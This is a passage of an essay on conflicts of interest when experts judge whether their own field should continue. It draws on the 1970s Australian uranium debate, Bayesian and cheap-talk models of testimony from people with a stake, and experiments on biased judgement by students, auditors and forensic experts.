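# Conflict of interest when insiders judge whether their own technology should continue

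## Knowing how a technology works and judging whether it should continue

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as income or standing, tends to distort a judgement that a person owes to someone else. For example, a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest when choosing what to prescribe. A less familiar kind arises over the continuation question, which is whether a technology or line of research should go on, pause or stop. Most people who know the technology well are insiders, meaning that their income, career or standing depends on the field. They can explain better than anyone how the technology works, but they also have the most to lose if it ends.

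In the late 1970s, Australians argued over whether to mine uranium and sell it to countries with nuclear power stations. Brian Martin (1996), in *Introduction*, which opens his collection *Confronting the Experts*, recalls debating the question in the *Canberra Times*. Martin had a recent doctorate in theoretical physics and had joined the campaign against mining. His main opponents were Sir Ernest Titterton, a professor of nuclear physics, Sir Philip Baxter, a former head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, and John Grover, a mining engineer. Titterton wrote that virtually all experts supported nuclear power, and Grover made much the same claim about scientists and engineers. Martin found this hard to answer because most nuclear experts did support nuclear power.

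He replied that experts had often been wrong and that they had a vested interest, since nuclear power suited their careers and their view of the world. He also argued that nuclear science was not central to the dispute, and questioned whether knowing neutron scattering cross-sections, which measure how readily a nucleus deflects a passing neutron, conferred "a special right to pronounce on energy options".

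The first two replies prove little by themselves. Past mistakes by experts do not make anyone else more reliable, and a vested interest is a reason to check a claim, which may still be true. The reply about cross-sections is stronger but hasty, because some of the issues Martin thought decisive, such as environmental hazards and the spread of nuclear weapons, depend on technical questions that a layman cannot easily judge.

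An official inquiry heard both sides of the same dispute. Fox, Kelleher and Kerr (1976), in *Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry First Report*, drew on evidence from 281 people, including Titterton and Baxter. They found that some opponents of nuclear energy made "wildly exaggerated statements" about its dangers. They were more surprised by the lack of objectivity in "not a few" of its supporters, including distinguished scientists, whom they did not name. They also pointed out that some eminent nuclear scientists flatly opposed further development. Their complaint about the supporters carries more weight than Martin's because the three commissioners were not campaigning for either side.

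### A description of a situation

In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, most often money. Thompson (2009) stresses in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that secondary interests are usually legitimate. They become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

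*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a somewhat different definition, which Michael Davis and Andrew Stark gave in 2001. A person has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires judgement on someone else's behalf and have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. The interest need not be financial. It can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion" or other feature of the situation that makes the person's judgement less reliable than normal. The relationship condition narrows the definition. Titterton, writing to a newspaper as a citizen with opinions, arguably owed its readers no particular service. But once he offered the agreement of experts as a reason to accept nuclear power, he was asking readers to rely on his profession's judgement, so the definition fits.

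Under either definition, having a conflict of interest does not imply wrongdoing. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treats a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the professional in it. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect. Thompson gives practical reasons for not investigating motives: an investigation would be intrusive, outsiders can seldom tell what motivated a decision, and the people who made it do not always know either.

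### Five questions in one

"Should this continue?" bundles together several questions that call for different kinds of knowledge. For a nuclear power station they are roughly these:

1. What will the plant do? How much electricity will it produce, at what cost and with what waste?
2. How likely are the various harms, and how bad would they be?
3. What are the alternatives, including coal, wind, sunlight and using less energy?
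4. How much risk and expense is the electricity worth?
5. Who may impose the risk on whom, and with whose consent?

The people who design and run a nuclear plant know best how it will behave. A reactor engineer can say what the core does when a pump fails, and few outsiders could check the answer. But this expertise does not guarantee balanced reporting, even on technical questions. Fox and colleagues found abundant evidence that scientists, engineers and administrators in the nuclear business had at times painted "excessively optimistic pictures" of safety and performance, including past performance.

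The likelihood of harm is only partly an engineering matter. According to the National Academies' *Science and Its Limits*, a reactor risk assessment must separately estimate the probability of each sequence of events leading to an accident and the consequences of each. Engineers know about valves and pumps, but the consequences depend on the weather, where people live and what radiation does to the body. Martin (1982) examined the public writings of Leslie Kemeny, a senior lecturer in nuclear engineering and a prolific advocate of nuclear power. Kemeny had written that the survivors of Hiroshima showed no more cancer or leukaemia than the national average, but the rates of both had risen substantially. One engineer chosen by an opponent may not be representative, but the mistake was outside the engineering in which Kemeny had trained.

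Engineers may not know even the probability of an accident. Fox and colleagues list 151 power reactors in operation worldwide at the end of 1975. If each had already run for ten years without a catastrophe, which is a generous assumption, the record would cover about 1,500 reactor-years. If the true risk of catastrophe were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a clean record that long would be about 86%. At a risk of one in a million, it would be about 99.8%. Experts could therefore hardly use the record to distinguish between two risks that differ a hundredfold, and had to rely on models and judgement.

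Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, coined the word "trans-scientific" in 1972 for questions of fact that scientists can state in scientific terms but cannot answer. A published reply, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for trust in insiders because later research may expose an insider's bad guess about something that is merely unknown so far, but a guess about something inherently unanswerable can never be tested.

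Insiders know their own technology very well but know the alternatives only about as well as any educated person does. Kemeny suggested in 1981 that all solar-based devices, including windmills, might use more energy than they ever deliver. Martin answered that within six to twelve months, a large wind generator produces as much energy as it took to build.

The remaining questions are how much the electricity is worth and whether anyone has the right to impose the risk, and engineering training covers neither. At Ranger, the proposed mine, Aboriginal people opposed mining in the area, and some wanted recognition as owners of the land. Nuclear physics has no bearing on whether a company may mine there against their wishes. Fox and colleagues concluded that, once the matters of fact were resolved, many of the remaining questions were "social and ethical", and that the final decision should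 rest with "the ordinary man", given a sufficient understanding of the science. They acknowledged that their findings of fact might prove more valuable than their recommendations, because people readily reach different conclusions on such broad issues.

Requiring the public to understand a technology before judging it gives insiders influence again, because somebody has to explain it. A person who chooses which hazards to explain, and what to compare them with, can sway the public's verdict without offering an opinion on values. Arguably, people who have handled a hazard for decades also have a more realistic sense of what is at stake than people who have only read about it. That seems a fair reason to hear them at length, but it does not entitle them to a larger vote on who should bear the risk.

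### What an insider stands to lose

The most obvious stake is money, but Thompson also includes professional advancement, recognition, favours to friends and family, and help for students and colleagues. He thinks rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and he does not consider it more corrupting than the other interests.

These stakes grow when the question is whether a whole technology should continue. Insiders lose their salaries if the field stops, though they may find other jobs. Their shares or options in their employer can lose value even earlier, as soon as a halt looks likely, because the price depends on what buyers expect. Their skills may not transfer, since twenty years of experience in reactor physics is worth much less in an industry without reactors. Their reputations depend on the field continuing to matter. The US government's Office of Research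 Integrity describes the wish for recognition and advancement as common and legitimate, but warns that researchers may "knowingly or unknowingly" let it take precedence over their duties. Many of their friends are also colleagues or former students whose jobs depend on the same decision.

Belief in one's life's work is harder to classify. An engineer who supports nuclear power because she thinks it saves lives is acting on a primary interest, but she may also wish not to have spent thirty years on a mistake, which is a secondary interest. Other people, and perhaps the engineer herself, will find the two motives hard to tell apart. Such insiders are a clear case of what the philosopher Alexander Guerrero calls interested experts, people who know a subject well and also have distinctive preferences or values about it.

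Martin thought such interests influenced what Titterton and Baxter wrote over the years. By his account, both men acknowledged a link between civil nuclear power and nuclear weapons in the 1960s, because they hoped to keep open the option of an Australian bomb. They denied the link in the 1970s, when it had become a central argument against nuclear power. This reversal suggests Martin may be right, but someone might honestly have thought that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, weakened the link.

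The critics also had stakes of their own. Martin says in *Writing Nuclear Knights*, his account of the booklet he produced about the two men, that he had been active in the anti-uranium movement since 1976. His friends were in the movement, and his standing as a critic of experts grew out of it. He did send both men the manuscript for comment before publication, and Baxter responded by threatening to sue.

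### When nobody can leave the room

The usual remedy for a serious conflict of interest is recusal, in which the person withdraws from the decision. This is feasible for one patient or one grant because another competent judge is available, but even then it is imperfect. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis discusses an engineering professor whom a university invites to help award research grants while the professor is applying for one. The university's vice-president proposes that the professor take no part in decisions about that application. Davis objects that the money is limited, so the professor still gains by marking down competing proposals, and that the professor's leaving the room reminds everyone who stays whose proposal is under discussion. The professor might also "bend over backward to be fair" and be too kind to the competitors. Davis argues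 that even the professor cannot know whose interest the professor's judgement will serve. He advises the professor to decline the seat or give up the application.

The experts in a field cannot all follow that advice when the question is whether the field itself should continue. If every nuclear engineer withdrew from judging nuclear power, few people who understand how a reactor fails would be left to judge it. Fox and colleagues had part-time advisers on ecology, law, economics and other subjects, but only their specialist in nuclear technology and metallurgical engineering was available full-time for most of the inquiry.

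The extent of the problem depends on which stakes count as conflicts. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers published between 2000 and 2024 on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found that 27.65% of the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author with a company affiliation. Barring these authors would leave many others to consult, but the remaining academics also have careers, grants and reputations in the field. Under Davis and Stark's broad notion of an interest, hardly anyone who knows the subject is free of one. Rules that disqualify people for every shared stake can become absurd. Harvard's Ash Center describes a case that Archon Fung and Dennis Thompson criticise, in which an education economist could not work on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, like tens of millions of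 other Americans.

Davis measures an engineer's independence against what a competent member of the profession would do. This comparison can reveal a skewed judgement when only one member has an unusual stake, but not when the whole profession shares that stake, because the skewed judgement then looks normal. Thompson similarly considers peer review a better check on the results of particular projects than on the direction of a whole research enterprise.

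The majority that Titterton and Grover cited is therefore hard to interpret. Nuclear experts may have favoured nuclear power because the evidence supported it, but three other causes could explain some or all of that majority.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that people steer towards a conclusion they want, usually without realising it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party skewed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that they believed what they said.

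Self-selection begins before people join a field. Those who already approve of it tend to enter and stay, while those who dislike it train for something else. The members of a profession can therefore strongly favour continuing it even if none of them has reasoned badly.

Insiders who have doubts about a technology may keep them private, which makes the field look more united to the public than it is. Some have reason to be careful. In *Nuclear suppression*, Martin (1986) collected cases from many countries in which scientists and technologists seem to have suffered for views opposed to those of the nuclear industry, in some cases losing their careers.

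## What theory says about testimony from people with a stake

Readers of the *Canberra Times* who knew no nuclear physics had to decide whether to believe Titterton or Martin, and they could check little of what either man wrote. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to decide which of two rival experts deserves more trust:

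- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including those who award degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because only another expert can check most of an expert's premises. A novice may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, though he warns that a well-coached speaker can imitate it. He thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Few people today can check a forecast of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day will know whether it was correct. For nuclear power in 1976, though, the most important forecast was that catastrophes would be extremely rare,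 and 1,500 reactor-years without one were too few to test it.

Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust the other more. This rule would not have settled the uranium dispute, because both Titterton and Martin had stakes. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline. Its members might, for instance, habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funds, and a novice who asked a second member for confirmation would hear the same exaggeration.

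Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that novices cannot apply these criteria without the expertise they lack. For example, critics accuse climate sceptics of serving their funders, and the sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige. Levy does not think the two accusations are equally sound, but he argues that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust cannot tell which incentives distort judgement more. Novices have the same difficulty with agreement among experts, because scientists have to rely on one another's work, and telling healthy reliance from groupthink takes knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so those who start by trusting the wrong people will stay wrong even when they apply the criteria.

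This seems right about close comparisons, but it is less of a problem for crude ones. A novice can see that a reactor designer would lose more than a hydrologist if reactors stopped, but can't work out by reasoning alone how much such a loss would bias a person's judgement. Finding that out takes experiments and records, though theory can show how much depends on the answer.

### Interested experts on a jury

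Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, sets three conditions for an interested expert. The person must have expert knowledge and distinctive values, and it must not be the case that morality or reason clearly requires everyone else to share those values. One of Guerrero's imaginary cases is Ginny Morgan, a biochemist at a company that develops genetically modified crops. She campaigns for rules that would permit these crops because she believes they are vital to reducing hunger.

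In the United States, lawyers can remove prospective jurors for a stated reason such as bias, and a limited number of others without giving a reason. Guerrero thinks this wrongly excludes many people who know something useful. He separates narrow interests, which concern the wealth or health of a person, their family and their close friends, from broad interests, which concern what is good for others. He would pick jurors at random and exclude only those with a narrow interest in the case or a personal tie to one of the parties.

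He gives several reasons for keeping people with broad interests. Everyone has such interests, even people whose lives have never touched the subject. Distance from a subject can also mislead. In an example he borrows from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, jurors who don't know how people talk on the waterfront might mistake a sailor's colourful abuse for a real threat. A person who cares about a problem also has reason to get the facts right. Someone who works to reduce sexual assault, for example, wants courts to convict the guilty, not as many people as possible.

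Guerrero's argument protects fewer insiders than it may seem to. Morgan's concern about hunger is broad, but her salary is a narrow interest, and Guerrero acknowledges that people may deceive themselves about which of the two motivates them. Under his rule, an employee with shares in a company could not sit on a jury whose verdict might ruin it. A retired engineer with no pension or shares at stake would be more easily admitted. Guerrero also thinks it is usually better for experts, whether or not they have a stake, to share their knowledge as witnesses than as jurors, because everyone hears what a witness says and somebody has examined the witness's credentials.

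A random jury would seldom include more than one or two experts with a stake in the subject, whereas a panel of nuclear engineers might consist entirely of them. Guerrero thinks the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant expertise has a stake and all their interests favor the same conclusion. In an earlier chapter, *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, he points out that disclosure does little good in that situation because the audience already knows about the stake. Agreement among the experts is reassuring only if their incentives differ.

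### How far to discount an insider's word

A listener can calculate the discount with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 0.5 that continuing some technology is beneficial, then asks a disinterested expert, who says "continue" with probability 0.8 if continuing is beneficial and 0.2 if it is not. If the expert says "continue", the likelihood ratio, which measures the weight of that statement as evidence, is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Multiplying the even starting odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. If the expert says "stop", the same calculation gives 0.20.

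An insider is more inclined to say "continue" whether or not continuing is beneficial. If the probability of saying it is 0.95 when continuing is beneficial and 0.70 when it is not, "continue" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.36 and raises the listener's probability that continuing is beneficial to 0.58. The table adds two other kinds of insider. All the figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.

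| Speaker | Chance of "continue" if beneficial | Chance of "continue" if not | Listener's probability after "continue" | Listener's probability after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Insider | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Better-informed insider who hides half of all doubts | 0.975 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Insider who gains by warning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

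A listener who overlooked the insider's stake would arrive at 0.80 when only 0.58 was justified, but 0.58 is still higher than 0.5. A stake can reduce a statement's weight as evidence, even to zero if the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, but it does not turn the statement into evidence for the opposite. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a technology must be dangerous because its makers praise it.

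Insiders may also know more than disinterested experts, and the third row covers this case. The insider's private judgement is right 95% of the time, but the insider says "continue" in half the cases where that judgement is negative. Hearing "continue" brings the listener only to 0.65, which is less than a worse-informed but candid expert would justify. Hearing "stop" brings the listener down to 0.05, so the public benefits from the insider's extra knowledge mainly when the insider gives a warning.

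*Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* makes a related argument about drug trials. A company that sponsors a trial may bias the result, but it may also pay for a larger and better-designed trial than anyone else could afford. Marking down every sponsored trial by the same amount would ignore the second effect and undervalue some good studies. The paper instead proposes following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is to use all the evidence one has, including what one knows about its source. For insiders, this means estimating separately how much they know and how much they hold back, rather than applying a single discount for having a stake.

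### Warnings that cost the speaker something

In the table, the ordinary insider's "stop" moves the listener further than the disinterested expert's does, to 0.14 instead of 0.20. This shows the value of testimony against interest, a statement that would harm the speaker if people believed it or acted on it. The insider says "stop" 30% of the time when continuing is not beneficial and only 5% of the time when it is, a ratio of six to one. The disinterested expert's ratio is four to one.

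The absence of a warning is poor reassurance, because on the same figures this insider speaks up in only 30% of the cases where continuing would do harm.

The strength of the warning depends on the 5% figure, which holds only if insiders seldom say "stop" for any reason except danger. But an engineer may have quarrelled with the management, signed a book contract or taken a job with a campaign group. A company may call for strict rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. The last row of the table shows an insider with exactly the opposite incentives, whose "stop" lowers the listener's probability only to 0.42 and whose "continue" would be the surprising statement.

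So a listener has to ask what a particular speaker stands to lose by a particular statement, which can't be settled just by knowing that the speaker works in the field. Someone who resigns and forfeits valuable shares to warn the public has given up something that outsiders can verify, though even that person may hope for admiration or a new career. Someone who says in general terms that their own product is powerful enough to be dangerous may lose nothing, and could even attract investors. Warnings from employees of AI companies need the same scrutiny.

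### Ten experts with one bias

Titterton and Grover relied on the number of experts who agreed. Such agreement is very strong evidence if the experts judge independently. Suppose ten experts are each as accurate as the disinterested one above. If continuing is beneficial, the chance that all ten say "continue" is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.107. If continuing is not beneficial, the chance is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. The likelihood ratio is 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million.

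Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that some common influence, such as a shared source of funds, makes all ten say "continue" regardless of the truth. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The chance that all ten agree on "continue" is then:

- if continuing is beneficial: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.107 = 0.643
- if it is not: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.0000001 = 0.600

The ratio falls from a million to about 1.07, and the listener's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Adding more experts does not help, and greater accuracy helps only up to a point. With a 0.6 chance of a common bias, the ratio for a unanimous "continue" cannot exceed 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.67.

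Unanimous agreement in this field is even weaker evidence than one expert's opinion. A single "continue" has a likelihood ratio of 1.35. Ten people who each make a mistake one time in five should rarely all agree, so when they do, the probability that a common influence is at work rises from 0.6 to about 0.97. If one of the ten had said "stop", the listener could have ruled out that influence, and the nine-to-one majority would have had a ratio of more than 65,000. This contrast is partly an artefact of the model, because real biases tilt opinions without dictating them. Still, open disagreement within a field is some evidence that its members are judging independently.

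Even a 1% chance of the common bias reduces the ratio for ten unanimous experts from about a million to about 12, which is still good evidence.

Goldman proves a similar point with two experts. Suppose a listener knows that expert X believes a hypothesis and then learns that expert Y believes it too. The second opinion multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

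If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the result is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same in both cases.

This does not mean that outsiders should ignore a consensus. Goldman thinks novices may often presume that scientists have some independence, because scientists criticise one another's work. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to him that people should treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. His position seems more sensible when insiders judge whether their technology should continue, because they share an economic interest as well as teachers. But anyone can allege a common bias, and Levy points out that climate sceptics do.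 The allegation deserves more weight if people with other employers and sources of income reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

### Agreement that comes from who joined

Self-selection alone can heavily skew opinion within a field. Suppose 1,000 people might train as nuclear engineers, and half of them approve of nuclear power while half disapprove. If 20% of the approvers and 2% of the disapprovers join the profession, it gains 100 approvers and 10 disapprovers. About 91% of the new members are then in favour, although nobody has changed their mind. This kind of self-selection occurs in philosophy of religion, which believers are more likely than non-believers to take up.

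Departures can widen the gap. If 2% of approvers and 10% of disapprovers leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 96% of the group will be in favour after ten years.

In this example, the 91% carries no more information about nuclear power than the even split among the candidates did. An outsider who knew the joining rates could undo the effect. Approvers are ten times as likely to join, so the outsider would divide the profession's odds of 10 to 1 by ten and get even odds. If 99% of the profession were in favour, the same correction would give odds of about 10 to 1 among the candidates, a large majority even before anyone joined. But outsiders seldom know the joining rates.

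Self-selection does not show that the approvers are wrong, either. Some people may approve of a technology and enter the field because they have already studied it carefully. Others may enter with doubts and lose them as they learn more. Guerrero calls people whose expertise came first and shaped their values "Learners", and considers them especially promising as jurors. It would help to know how the ten doubters in the example felt after some years in the profession. If most of them had come to approve, they might have learned good reasons to do so in their training. But they would also have acquired salaries and friends in the industry by then, so the change would be hard to interpret.

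### Cheap talk

The speakers in these examples have fixed habits, but real insiders choose their words based on how they expect the public to react, and the public knows it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this situation mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender has information and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot verify them.

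In the standard example, the truth is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, *t* is the scale on which a technology ought to continue, where 0 means stopping it and 1 means expanding it fully. The insider knows *t*, but the public does not. The public chooses a level *y* and wants it to equal *t*, so its loss is (*y* − *t*)². The insider wants a somewhat higher level, *t* + *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, the insider's bias. If *b* is 0.1, the insider always wants a level 0.1 higher than is best for the public.

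The insider cannot credibly report the exact value of *t*. If the public believed such reports, an insider who knew that *t* was 0.5 would say 0.6. A public that expected this would subtract 0.1, which would give the insider a reason to say 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the insider says only whether *t* is "low" or "high", meaning below or above some dividing point *a*. On hearing "low", the public chooses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. On hearing "high", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. The insider will report truthfully only if, when *t* is exactly *a*, both responses are equally attractive. The insider's favourite level at that point is *a* + *b*, so it must lie halfway between the two:

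*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. The public chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An insider at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. Three credible messages would require a bias below one-twelfth, so this insider can send at most two. The dividing point falls as the bias grows, and it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria take this form, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

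"High" covers 70% of the scale and "low" covers 30%, so the insider's reassurance is vaguer than their warning. The same imbalance in the Bayesian example came from assuming that the insider leaned towards "continue". Here it arises because each side anticipates how the other will act.

Even this crude exchange reduces the public's average squared error to 0.031, from about 0.083 if it received no message and chose 0.5. But if the public let the insider decide, the insider would always choose *t* + 0.1, and the squared error would be only 0.01. In this model, the public does better by letting the insider decide than by taking the insider's advice whenever the bias is small enough for advice to be informative. This result counts against having insiders advise without deciding, but the model assumes that the insider knows the truth perfectly and has the same modest bias whatever the truth is.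 An engineer whose career would end with the technology may want it to continue at a substantial level even when *t* is zero, and the bias is then largest where the public most needs a candid answer.

Chung and Harbaugh studied a related game using a mathematical model and an experiment. An adviser, such as a salesperson with two products, recommends one of two options and benefits only if the listener takes one of them. When the adviser's stakes in the two options were similar enough, recommendations were persuasive and made listeners less likely to take neither. When listeners knew that the adviser favoured one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often took neither. By analogy, a nuclear engineer may give good advice about which of two reactors is better but poor advice about whether to build one at all.

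Adding advisers does not always solve the problem. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, consider a decision maker with two perfectly informed experts, whose biases may differ in direction and size. Direction matters because two experts who both want more of a technology have little reason to expose each other's exaggerations, whereas an expert who wants less of it has a reason to. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding senders can harm the receiver because the senders reveal less.

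Testimony is more credible when the speaker would suffer for being wrong. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero recalls the story of the officials who oversaw China Southern Airlines' preparations for the year 2000 computer bug and were aboard a plane in flight as the new year began. Arrangements like this work only if any failure shows up soon and plainly enough to hurt the person who gave the assurance, so they would do little to support a claim about nuclear waste over thousands of years.

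### Whether mentioning the stake is a fallacy

Insiders often reply that critics should answer their arguments and ignore their salaries. Logicians call attacking the speaker instead of the argument an ad hominem, and judging a claim by its origin alone a genetic fallacy. The Society of Toxicology took a similar view in 2008, when it stated that people should judge studies on scientific merit "without regard for the funding source".

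The reply is correct about any argument the audience can check, such as Kemeny's suggestion about the energy cost of windmills. The calculation gives the same result whoever pays the person doing it, so Martin was right to answer with figures rather than a remark about Kemeny's job, which would have proved nothing.

A speaker's stake is relevant when the audience has to take the speaker's word. If an engineer says she judges that a reactor's containment will hold, a novice has no premises to examine. The novice's only evidence is that this engineer said so, and its weight depends on how likely she would be to say so if it were false. Her stake affects that probability, so it is part of the evidence.

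Economists make a similar distinction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories of direct communication into two groups. In one, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. In the other, known as "cheap talk", people can lie without penalty. A stake can matter even when people cannot lie, because they still choose what to reveal. A company could publish an accurate, checkable list of a product's benefits and leave out its harms. If the public knew the company had tested for those harms, its refusal to release the results would be a reason for suspicion.

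Many arguments that an outsider could check in principle are too difficult to check in practice. Elliott (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, examines a proposal by James Conrad and Richard Becker to judge the credibility of research by ten criteria, such as peer review and the public release of data, without considering who paid for it. Elliott objects that nearly all of these criteria are themselves only indirect signs of good research, and that there is little evidence that they work. He sees no good reason to use them but exclude the source of funding, which has some evidence behind it. He also cites Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, who thought that peer reviewers could hardly keep up with the ways in which drug companies produced favourable results. If expert reviewers cannot check a study properly, the public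 is in effect relying on testimony.

Elliott does not recommend distrusting everyone with a financial interest. He thinks suspicion is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

1. The findings are ambiguous, need a good deal of interpretation or are hard to establish.
2. Somebody has a strong incentive to influence them in ways that make them less credible.
3. The same person or institution has the opportunity to do so.

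A company that tests whether its new battery works has little reason to fool itself, because customers will soon find out. The same company meets all three conditions when it studies whether the battery poses a subtle health risk. The conditions can also apply outside industry. Elliott mentions the US Department of Energy studying its own disposal of nuclear waste, and environmental groups with ideological reasons to exaggerate a hazard. He thinks some of these groups pose less of a threat than industry or government, since they often have less money at stake and fewer resources to influence research, but he would like better evidence on this.

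These conditions separate the questions in the nuclear dispute fairly well. Anyone with access to the records can check how much electricity a station has produced, so an insider's interest matters little there, even if the industry sometimes described its performance too favorably. But in 1976 the operating record could not settle how likely a rare catastrophe was. The industry's future depended partly on the answer, and the industry had much of the relevant expertise. Insiders' testimony on that question therefore had to be discounted heavily, although it was also the question on which outsiders were least able to offer a judgment of their own.

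## Experiments on judgement under a conflict of interest

An engineer who favours nuclear power may know something that outsiders do not, may have entered the field because she already approved of it, or may be protecting her job. Observation alone cannot separate these causes, so it cannot show how much to discount insiders' judgement for their stake. An experimenter can separate them by giving everyone the same information and assigning the stakes at random. If the groups then disagree by more than chance would explain, neither knowledge nor self-selection can be the reason.

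### Taking a side before reading the file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) paired students of law and public policy as the two sides of a lawsuit. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. A Texas judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this figure. Each student privately wrote down what settlement a neutral person would call fair and guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they did not settle, the judge's award applied. The defendant started with $10, and each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 (Autor, 2006, lecture notes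 *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

The experimenters varied only when the students learned which side they were on. Half knew before they opened the file, and the other half found out after they had read it and written down both judgements. Among students who knew their side from the start, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than defendants did. In the other group the gap was about $6,900, which can only be chance, since nobody knew their side yet. About 28% of the pairs who knew their sides early failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The students also rated the importance of 16 arguments. Landeo (2014) reports in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that those who had known their side while reading favoured their own side's arguments more strongly.

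An engineer learns most of what she knows about reactors after joining the profession, much as the first group read the file after learning which side they were on. The result therefore gives some support to Guerrero's preference for people who gained their expertise before they formed their commitments.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They found that the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing their roles. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. The original gap between 28% and 6% is probably near the top of the plausible range.

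### Professionals hired by one side

Students might be easier to sway than people with training and a code of ethics. Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors judged five accounting problems that had no clear solution under the accounting rules. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21% of the time, a gap of about 0.37 of the standard deviation between individuals. Age and experience made no difference. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

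An investor may welcome caution, so the second group is not a neutral baseline, and the experiment cannot show which group's judgements were further from a fair reading. But it does show that a sentence about who was paying could change people's answers even when they had good reason to be careful. The participants had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

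A larger effect appeared among forensic experts, who assess how dangerous an offender is likely to be. In real trials, lawyers look for experts who will help them, and that choice alone might explain a gap between the two sides' experts. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same files.

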